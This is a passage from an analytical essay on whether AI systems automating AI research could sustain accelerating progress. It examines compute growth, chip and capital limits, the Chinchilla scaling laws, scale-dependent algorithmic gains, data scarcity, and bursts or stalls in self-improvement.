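Reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending separate compute "to train models" from research compute, but Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the two labels mean. If the labels are literal, research used a third as much compute as training, the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed. In Epoch AI's analysis, everything except final training runs used nine times as much compute as those runs. Replacing one constant ratio with another would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, which depend only on changes over time. But a ratio this uncertain could easily have changed from year to year without outsiders noticing.

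The labels also affect how much weight labour gets. According to press reports, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. The next table compares that figure with three measures of research compute. Its last column applies the condition for σ = 1, that labour's share multiplied by r must exceed 1.

| What counts as research compute | Compute | Labour's share | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
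| The reported research item | $1 billion | 41% | 2.4 |
| The same item, adjusted by Epoch AI | $2 billion | 26% | 3.9 |
| All research and development except final runs | $4.5 billion | 13% | 7.4 |

Labour's true share could be lower than these figures because the salaries include staff who do no research, or higher because they exclude pay in company stock. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The central estimates of r, which range from 0.83 to 1.89, fall short of the requirement whichever measure is right, but the size of the shortfall varies widely.

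Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI researchers. The closest figure is from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The share could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of OpenAI's research compute, although Cunningham and colleagues assume that running the models still costs little compared with salaries and experiments.

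This missing figure would be especially informative because, if laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the share they spend on AI researchers shows how much research effort would rise with 1% more AI researchers. If that share kept growing as machine labour got cheaper, it would suggest a σ above 1, because laboratories would be replacing experiments with thinking. A shrinking share would suggest a σ below 1.

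### How fast the stock is growing

The world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly, but the usual estimate of its growth is now slightly out of date. Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes a surge in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. According to more recent Epoch AI figures, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about that rate too, and it is already close, having grown 2.6-fold in the latest year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations.

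The leading laboratories' stock of AI chips has grown faster than the world's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips, so they could still grow by taking a larger share.

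If the two companies start with 20% of the world's stock and grow fourfold a year while that stock grows threefold, their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, this takes a little over three years. After that, they can't grow faster than the industry that supplies them.

Power is one limit on that industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also reports that the record for computing capacity doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power if earlier trends continued. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that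 all the AI chips counted worldwide would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, not including cooling and other equipment.

Local opposition also makes sites harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of cancellations over three years. That three-year sum is less than a tenth of what the industry now invests in one year, so opposition slows construction in some places more than it limits total construction.

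Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip, at nearly two thirds of component costs. A shortage of memory would therefore raise the price of chips a great deal, though this doesn't prove that memory factories are the limit. Factories can still expand output quickly in some cases. Broadcom, which helps to make Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power.

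Capital may be the hardest limit to overcome. The industry's investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and it used up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Three doublings would bring investment to nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

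Chip supply already seems to be falling behind demand. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though computation normally gets cheaper over time.

Still, compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, and from now on annual spending stays flat while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

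### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute and that better algorithms come only from experiments. Researchers, whether human or machine, are never the constraint. In the long run this gives:

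growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimated e at 0.454, so doubling a model's training compute without changing its algorithms lengthens its horizon by about 37%. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. If compute growth then slows from fourfold to twofold a year, compute takes twice as long to double, and the horizon's doubling time also doubles, for example from seven months to fourteen.

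A test of part of the model compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them mostly show the effect of compute. A single value of e fitted the data well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Adjusting for an inefficient balance between data and model size removed part of that levelling-off. Two families are not much evidence, and the test can't show whether algorithms depend only on experiments.

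They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, which have compute growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On those projections, a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, rather than the 2029 implied by past trends. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the past trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays grow further, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50%.

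Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast assumes no software explosion, so it doesn't address whether AI researchers could keep progress going without more chips. Including human researchers in the forecast changes little. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

Recent data fit the proportional rule less well. In the years the study covers, OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Since 2023, horizons have grown at a natural-log rate of 1.93 a year, while OpenAI's total compute grew at about 1.4 a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because the horizons come from several companies and the compute from one. But if it is right, something besides the number of chips has sped up progress, such as new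 training methods or help from AI itself.

### From revenue to chips

In the economic loop, a laboratory spends revenue from its AI on more chips, so a chip serving customers now can help research later. In 2024, OpenAI used $1.8 billion of compute to run its models and took in about $3.7 billion of revenue, enough to pay for that compute and about as much again.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this economic loop and the software loop together would produce lasting acceleration. Each loop has a strength, roughly the percentage gain that comes back for each 1% gain that goes in. The loops are:

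- The software loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI and back.
- The loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly.
- The loop in which revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

Progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1. With made-up strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, no loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because they total 1.1. A software loop too weak to sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips might therefore do so in a growing economy.

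The result assumes that investment in chips and data rises in proportion to output. It also depends on five quantities that nobody has measured well. The hardest to measure may be how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over three years.

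The loop can be fast for a single company. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. But it got some of that compute by renting an entire data centre, and part of another, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave it hundreds of thousands more chips without adding to the world's stock.

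For the world as a whole, the loop from revenue to more chips is slower than the software loop because it depends on factories, construction sites and power grids. A laboratory can use a better algorithm on chips it already has, but before new revenue can add computing power, chips must be ordered, made and installed in data centres with enough electricity. Installation is no longer the main delay, since one cloud company, CoreWeave, cut it from about three months to a few weeks during 2025.

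Investors can shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives, and they have financed most of the laboratories' spending so far. The loop therefore depends on what they expect AI to earn. If they lose confidence, investment can fall even while AI keeps improving.

### Fixed, slowly growing and fast-growing compute

The conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration assume fixed compute, which is a fair approximation only if progress speeds up much faster than the chip stock grows. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months. At its current growth rate, the world's chip stock would more than double in that time. In the year and a half that Chan and colleagues calculate for a tenfold speed-up, the stock would grow about fourfold.

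If compute grows, a σ below 1 no longer means that research progress must fade. Labour eventually becomes so plentiful that only experiments limit progress, and efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. The next table shows the yearly gain in efficiency this would give, assuming that better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments a chip can run.

| Yearly growth in experiment compute | Efficiency gain, r = 0.8 | Efficiency gain, r = 1.2 |
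|---|---|---|
| None | Fades towards zero | Fades towards zero |
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.0 times |
| 4 times | 3.0 times | 5.3 times |

Slow growth in compute, such as the 1.3-fold growth that flat spending would eventually give, allows steady progress, but well below the recent pace. If compute grows 2.5 to 4 times a year, progress stays fast for either value of r, and it matters much less whether r is above 1. But if only tests close in size to the largest training runs are useful, extra chips help only when a laboratory doesn't use them all to make those runs larger.

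Fast growth in compute also makes the software loop harder to detect. A laboratory whose compute quadruples every year should make rapid progress even if its AI researchers contribute little, so a speed-up could come from the AI researchers, the chips or both. The slowdown in compute growth after 2028 in OpenAI's projections would make the two causes easier to tell apart. If chips were driving most of the progress, it should slow within months after compute growth does, as it does in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

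## What do scaling laws say each further gain will cost?

Scaling laws predict that each further cut in a model's error takes many times as much compute as the one before. A laboratory that can't get more chips can still improve its models by finding better algorithms, and scaling laws show how much better those algorithms have to be.

### The 2022 formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. They measured how badly each one predicted text. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its error is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. This formula fitted the results:

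error = E + P/N^a + Q/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model learned from. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited data, and together they make up the reducible error.

DeepMind tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With constants from a later correction, the formula gives Chinchilla an error of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974, of which only the last two terms, totaling 0.157, are reducible.

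Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less data. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller no longer changes the error, which means that a × P/N^a equals b × Q/D^b. N^a and D^b must then grow in proportion to each other, so the best N grows as compute^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as compute^(a/(a+b)). Putting these back into the formula gives:

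reducible error = constant × compute^(−ab/(a+b))

Halving the reducible error therefore takes 2^((a+b)/(ab)) times as much compute. With the original exponents, 0.339 and 0.285, that is about 90 times.

The original fit turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the first fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later confirmed from the published charts that the original paper had greatly overstated its precision, but that model size and data should still grow about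 equally.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of text, with the two exponents set equal.

| Constants from | a | b | ab/(a+b) | Compute needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |
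| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 51 times |

Raising both corrected exponents by one standard error reduces the 49 to about 40, and lowering them by the same amount increases it to about 60. Using different training text, or splitting the text into tokens differently, can change the figure much more. In experiments with small models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a combined exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, close to another team's range of 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.093, halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The figure of 49 is therefore a reasonable example, but it doesn't apply to every training setup.

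For a model like Chinchilla, 49 times the compute means about seven times the parameters and seven times the data. Total error falls 4%, from 1.974 to about 1.896. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.0%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%.

### Compute for practice and for thinking

Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The other is reasoning at answer time, in which a model uses more compute to write out a long chain of thought before it replies.

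Neither has a law as well established as the one for predicting text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds no study that cleanly relates compute to efficiency gains in reinforcement learning, though several report that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI cites 2025 work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. Such algorithms help more in longer training runs.

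Repeated attempts are the simplest way to use compute at answer time. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, 22 independent attempts succeed about 90% of the time and 44 succeed 99% of the time. Every further 22 attempts cut the failure rate about tenfold, which takes far less compute than a 49-fold increase. But real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to fail every time. Open-ended research also rarely has a program that can recognise a good result.

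Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. But the extra thinking uses compute every time the model runs, not just once during training. If an AI doing research generates ten times as many tokens per task, the same chips complete only a tenth as many tasks.

### Moving along the curve with the same chips

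Doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) has the same effect in the formula as doubling the number of chips, because error depends on effective compute. With the corrected exponents:

reducible error = constant × (physical compute × A)^(−0.178)

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can therefore still halve its reducible error if it makes its algorithms 49 times as efficient. Halving the error again requires another 49-fold gain in efficiency.

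| Algorithmic efficiency | Reducible error left | Efficiency added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 49 | 50% | 48 |
| 2,401 | 25% | 2,352 |
| 117,649 | 12.5% | 115,248 |

Each halving of reducible error requires multiplying efficiency by the same factor, so adding a fixed amount each year soon achieves very little. If that factor is 49, a laboratory that starts with 1 unit of efficiency and adds 48 every year would halve its reducible error in the first year and then need 49 years to halve it again.

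Efficiency has grown over time, and a commonly used estimate is that it triples each year. At that rate, a 49-fold gain in effective compute takes about three and a half years on a fixed stock of chips. If compute also grew fourfold a year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, and the same gain would take a little over a year and a half.

Whether each halving takes less time than the last depends on the returns to research (r), which the scaling law doesn't include. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and r at 1.2, each halving takes about a third less time than the previous one. With r at 0.8, each takes about 80% longer. Progress can therefore speed up or slow down whether each halving requires a lot more compute or only a little more.

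### Error on text and ability at research

A small drop in error can accompany a large gain in ability. By Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate, the 49-fold increase in effective compute that lowers Chinchilla's error by 4% would make its time horizon nearly six times as long. That doesn't show how much research would benefit, since a model may handle longer coding tasks and still choose poor experiments.

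The curve for a particular ability can also bend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* shows that simple power laws can't represent the turning points researchers observe on many tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic. It proposes a more flexible formula with several joined segments. Such a formula can fit a bend in existing data, but predicting a bend beyond the data is much harder.

Even for error on text, the constants describe one way of training, over the range the researchers tested. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the trend curve slightly for their largest models. The formula also fails at extremes. It predicts infinite error for a model trained on almost no data, although a real model can guess and keep its error finite, and it predicts that a larger model never does worse, although a very large model trained on little data can.

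*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest error from a given amount of training compute. A laboratory that wants to run many AI researchers may do better to train a smaller model on more data. Suppose it uses the same training compute as Chinchilla, but on a model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. By the corrected formula, this model is only as good as one trained at the best ratio with half the compute, but the same chips can run about four times as many copies of it as of Chinchilla.

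### Gains that appear only at large scale

Treating efficiency as a multiplier on compute means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by recreating older ways of building language models.

They started with a small modern Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that almost all current language models use. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together overestimated their combined effect. The product predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading earlier design, but the measured advantage was only 7.9 times.

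Then they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A Transformer without later improvements had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements saved a roughly constant share of compute. The LSTM's slope was clearly flatter. The Transformer's advantage over it grew from 7.9 times at a high level of error to 29 times at a lower one. Extending the lines to 2017 training budgets gave an advantage of about 77 times.

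Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data was another improvement whose benefit grew with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Following that recommendation wastes little compute when the budget is small, but the waste grows with the budget.

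Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the measurements of Gundlach and colleagues imply an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the better balance for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain. At a tiny budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the gain could be only about 20 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly attributes the improvement in core learning algorithms to the Transformer plus perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018.

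Some of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore be a few old discoveries that become more useful as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if laboratories kept training one type of modern Transformer with ever more compute, its measured efficiency would rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

If a laboratory's compute stopped growing, this extra gain would stop too. Forethought used an earlier version of the same results to compare growing and fixed compute budgets between 2017 and 2025. With budgets growing as they did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With every budget held at 10^18 operations, it doubled about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

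Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that if progress at constant training compute is half as fast, the estimate of r also halves. The estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the threshold for acceleration. The estimate of 2.68, which assumes that efficiency grows tenfold a year, would fall to 1.34, still above the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 should fall by less than half, because it already deducts for the discoveries that larger hardware used to make easy.

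Growing compute budgets also help researchers find new methods. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10^18 operations, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would break even at 10^19 operations and be 64 times as efficient at 10^25, but a laboratory that ran only the smallest test would have rejected it.

### How strong is the evidence?

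The weakest part of the argument is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues used budgets of at most 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, to draw conclusions about budgets of up to 10^23. The slopes could change at larger budgets. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, as few people have worked on scaling them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer and the better balance still explain most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller, though the exact multiples depend heavily on that difference.

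Their experiments also left out better training data, which may be the larger source of progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that it is, and Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times.

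Their experiment was also small. As Patel and Han point out, many improvements to models matter mainly because they stop very large training runs from breaking down, which a small test can't show. Careful filtering of data may help small models most, since large ones can absorb more low-quality text. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale until not filtering works best.

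Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over roughly the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need ever larger training runs do. But Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much depends on scale, because they treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10^22 operations in one and 20 times at 10^20 in the other.

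It is also unclear what the past dependence of progress on scale implies for a laboratory whose compute stops growing at a very high level. Forethought suggests that each new scale makes a new set of useful methods possible. A laboratory that stopped at today's scale, or a much larger one, might still have many of these methods left to find, but the historical record gives little evidence of how many.

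On balance, the evidence makes a software-only acceleration less likely than it would seem from the headline efficiency figures. Epoch AI reaches a similar view after weighing the dependence on scale against faster overall software progress, though it still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%.

### Scaling ladders

To judge a new method, laboratories can train a series of models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, instead of relying on one small test. They fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they care about. The further they can extend the curve, the more they can use small experiments in place of large ones.

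Chinchilla was an early success for scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 operations, then extrapolated the resulting curves to a budget about 190 times larger. They predicted that the best model would be a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and would need four times as much data. They trained Chinchilla to match that prediction, and it clearly beat Gopher.

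Marin's *About Delphi* describes a more recent test. Marin, a group that develops language models openly, published a forecast of a 25-billion-parameter model's final error before training the model. The forecast used 1/300 as much compute as the training run and was within 0.2% of the result.

This is accurate enough to be useful, but less impressive than it sounds, because most of the model's error is irreducible. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 0.2% change in total error at this size corresponds to a change of about 11% in compute. Doubling efficiency would lower the error by a little over 1%, so a ladder this accurate could easily detect a doubling but could miss a 10% improvement, which is about the size of many useful changes.

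Scaling-law forecasts get less accurate the further they extrapolate in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to only the smaller of Hoffmann and colleagues' models and used it to predict the larger ones. The formula had described the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the compute gap widened. Small errors in the slope cause much of this kind of inaccuracy. If the combined exponent of 0.178 is off by 0.01, the resulting error is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 40% over a 300-fold gap, and by more than a factor of two over a million-fold gap.

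The 2020 advice on model size shows how a flawed series of small training runs can mislead developers of larger models. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models with fewer than 100 million parameters and used the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Several companies then built models, including Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3, that were too large for the data they were trained on.

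Some methods fail when tested on a series of increasingly large models because the smaller models are too small to show any benefit. Epoch AI says reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, where many ideas look good at small scale but work less well than hoped at large scale.

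Better statistics can reduce the compute needed for ladders of test models. *A Hitchhikers Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that researchers can generally estimate a model's final error about a third of the way through training. A laboratory that stopped its tests at that point could run up to three times as many with the same compute. But the paper also finds that larger test models are usually more informative than smaller ones, which limits how far a laboratory can shrink its tests.

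How far ladders can forecast helps determine whether useful tests have to grow along with the largest training runs. If forecasts never work across more than a 300-fold gap, a tenfold larger training run needs a tenfold larger ladder, and a fixed stock of chips can't run more useful tests as models improve. The number of tests can grow only if forecasts keep working across wider gaps, say 3,000-fold and then 30,000-fold. AI researchers might achieve this, since designing better forecasts is largely statistics and analysis, but checking a forecast across a wider gap takes at least one large run.

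A ladder could also keep a laboratory from dropping the method that looked twice as wasteful at 10^18 operations. Tests at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 would show its advantage rising from a half to one to two, which would be a strong reason to continue with it. But the three tests together would take more than a hundred times as much compute as the smallest alone, so a laboratory with many ideas could run a ladder for only a few of them.

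### Running out of text

In the scaling formula, error depends on data as well as compute. If Chinchilla's training data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and its size grew without limit, its reducible error would fall from 0.157 to 0.075 and no further, however much compute was added.

Today's datasets are much larger, but they come from a finite supply of text. Patel and Han note that most of the datasets in their experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much a laboratory can improve its selection. Strict filtering leaves less text, so the model has to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

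Scarce data limits a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips less directly, because the laboratory isn't trying to train on ever more tokens. Forethought argues that better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset for any number of experiments. This works if new methods let a model learn more from each token. If they only let a smaller model match a larger one, the error from limited data doesn't shrink. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis that found most past progress came from learning more from each token, but Epoch AI warns that the analysis has very wide error ranges and that small changes to the method sometimes reverse the result.

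Quality may be the harder problem. Laboratories now pay experts to record how they do their work and build practice tasks from real software. These methods draw on what people already know, so they become less useful once AI is better than the experts. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to prevent acceleration, because it would lengthen every later step by the same proportion. If every doubling took 50% longer, doublings of 12 and 11.2 months would become 18 and 16.8 months, and each would still be shorter than the last.

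That argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If good data became harder to produce with every step beyond human ability, β would be higher, meaning that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. In the example with λ at 0.6, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 ends the acceleration.

Synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves, is the most promising way around the shortage of training data. It works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can attempt many mathematics problems, and a program can keep only the correct solutions for training the next model. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, and it played better than any human whose games it could have copied.

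Models can also learn from the output of larger models. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for about 3% of the compute. But a laboratory needs the larger model first, so this method reproduces existing abilities with less compute and doesn't by itself create new ones.

Sceptics doubt that synthetic data can teach the parts of research that are harder to check. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by Transformer, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, and that collecting it would take months or years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that a lack of human experts already limits the work. Forethought adds that AI systems will know new methods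 less well than old ones, because people have written millions of pages about the Transformer architecture and will have written none about its replacement.

Patel and Han report a more hopeful point from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that much past work on data consisted of trying a change and seeing whether the trained model improved, which automated researchers could also do. But each trial needs experiment compute, and generating the data needs inference compute. By some guesses, data generation already uses around 20% of a laboratory's compute. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips doubled that share, it would have a quarter less compute for everything else.

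## Would progress come in even steps, in bursts, or stall?

A scaling law gives the compute needed for each further gain, but not when that gain will come. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't imply that automated research will progress in even steps. Each generation of AI could improve the next by a similar factor in a similar time, but only under fairly special conditions.

### The smooth ladder

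Let A_n be the algorithmic efficiency of the nth generation of AI, and T_n the time that generation needs to produce the next one. The smooth-ladder assumption is:

A_(n+1) ÷ A_n = g, and T_n = T, for every generation

If g is 4 and T is six months, efficiency rises 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two.

On a fixed stock of compute, progress comes in even steps only if the feedback loop has a strength of exactly 1. For a laboratory that needs only cognitive labour, this strength is r. Cunningham and colleagues call the even case a knife-edge. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same boundary with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number that determines whether an epidemic spreads. Improvement starts to amplify itself when AI research crosses this boundary, which need not happen at any particular level of intelligence.

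If the strength is near 1, progress still comes in almost even steps for a long time. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for duplicated effort and the weight of labour, the eleventh doubling of efficiency takes 26% longer than the first if the strength is 0.9, and 17% less time if it is 1.1. The eleventh doubling takes 23 times as long as the first at a strength of 0.4, the low end of the range they consider, and less than a quarter as long at 3.6, the high end.

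Inputs that grow steadily can also produce a smooth ladder, even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose the strength is 0.5 and extra chips and staff raise efficiency by 10%. The better AI then adds another 5%, which adds 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. In general, the pace eventually settles at:

pace from growing inputs alone ÷ (1 − loop strength)

A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 by ten. Progress comes in even steps only if the strength stays the same. If the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because AI takes over more of the research, the pace increases to two and a half times what it was and then levels off. That speed-up would look dramatic, but it would fade if the chips and staff stopped growing.

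The strength of the loop can change a great deal even while the scaling curve stays smooth. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and this rate stays nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. But equal steps on the index may not help research equally. Cunningham and colleagues think the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

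### When AI improves only one part

AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this leads to what they call growth spurts. In their example, a training method consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose the efficiencies of the two parts, A1 and A2, start equal, so each part uses half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI makes the second part infinitely efficient, the first still uses as much compute as before. Total compute use can therefore at most halve, so overall efficiency can at most double.

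In the next table, AI doubles the efficiency of the second part every three months.

| Months | Efficiency of the second part | Overall efficiency | Gain in the last three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 9 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 12 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

The AI makes steady progress on its own part of the work all year, but overall progress nearly stops. Faster doublings would only make the stall come sooner. After the first three months, a laboratory might conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, and the loop might really have had a strength above 1 at that point.

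The stall ends if AI learns to improve the first part too. By month 12 that part uses 94% of the compute, so doubling its efficiency raises overall efficiency by 89%, much more than the first doubling of the second part did. Progress could therefore come in bursts, each starting when AI learns to improve whatever is holding the rest back.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the early bursts in areas where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect AI to help less with architectures, the basic designs of models, because testing a new one takes far more compute.

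### Ceilings and missing compute

A part can also stop improving because it reaches a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Claude was able to make a small training program 52 times as fast only because the original was so far from its limits. Other methods have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

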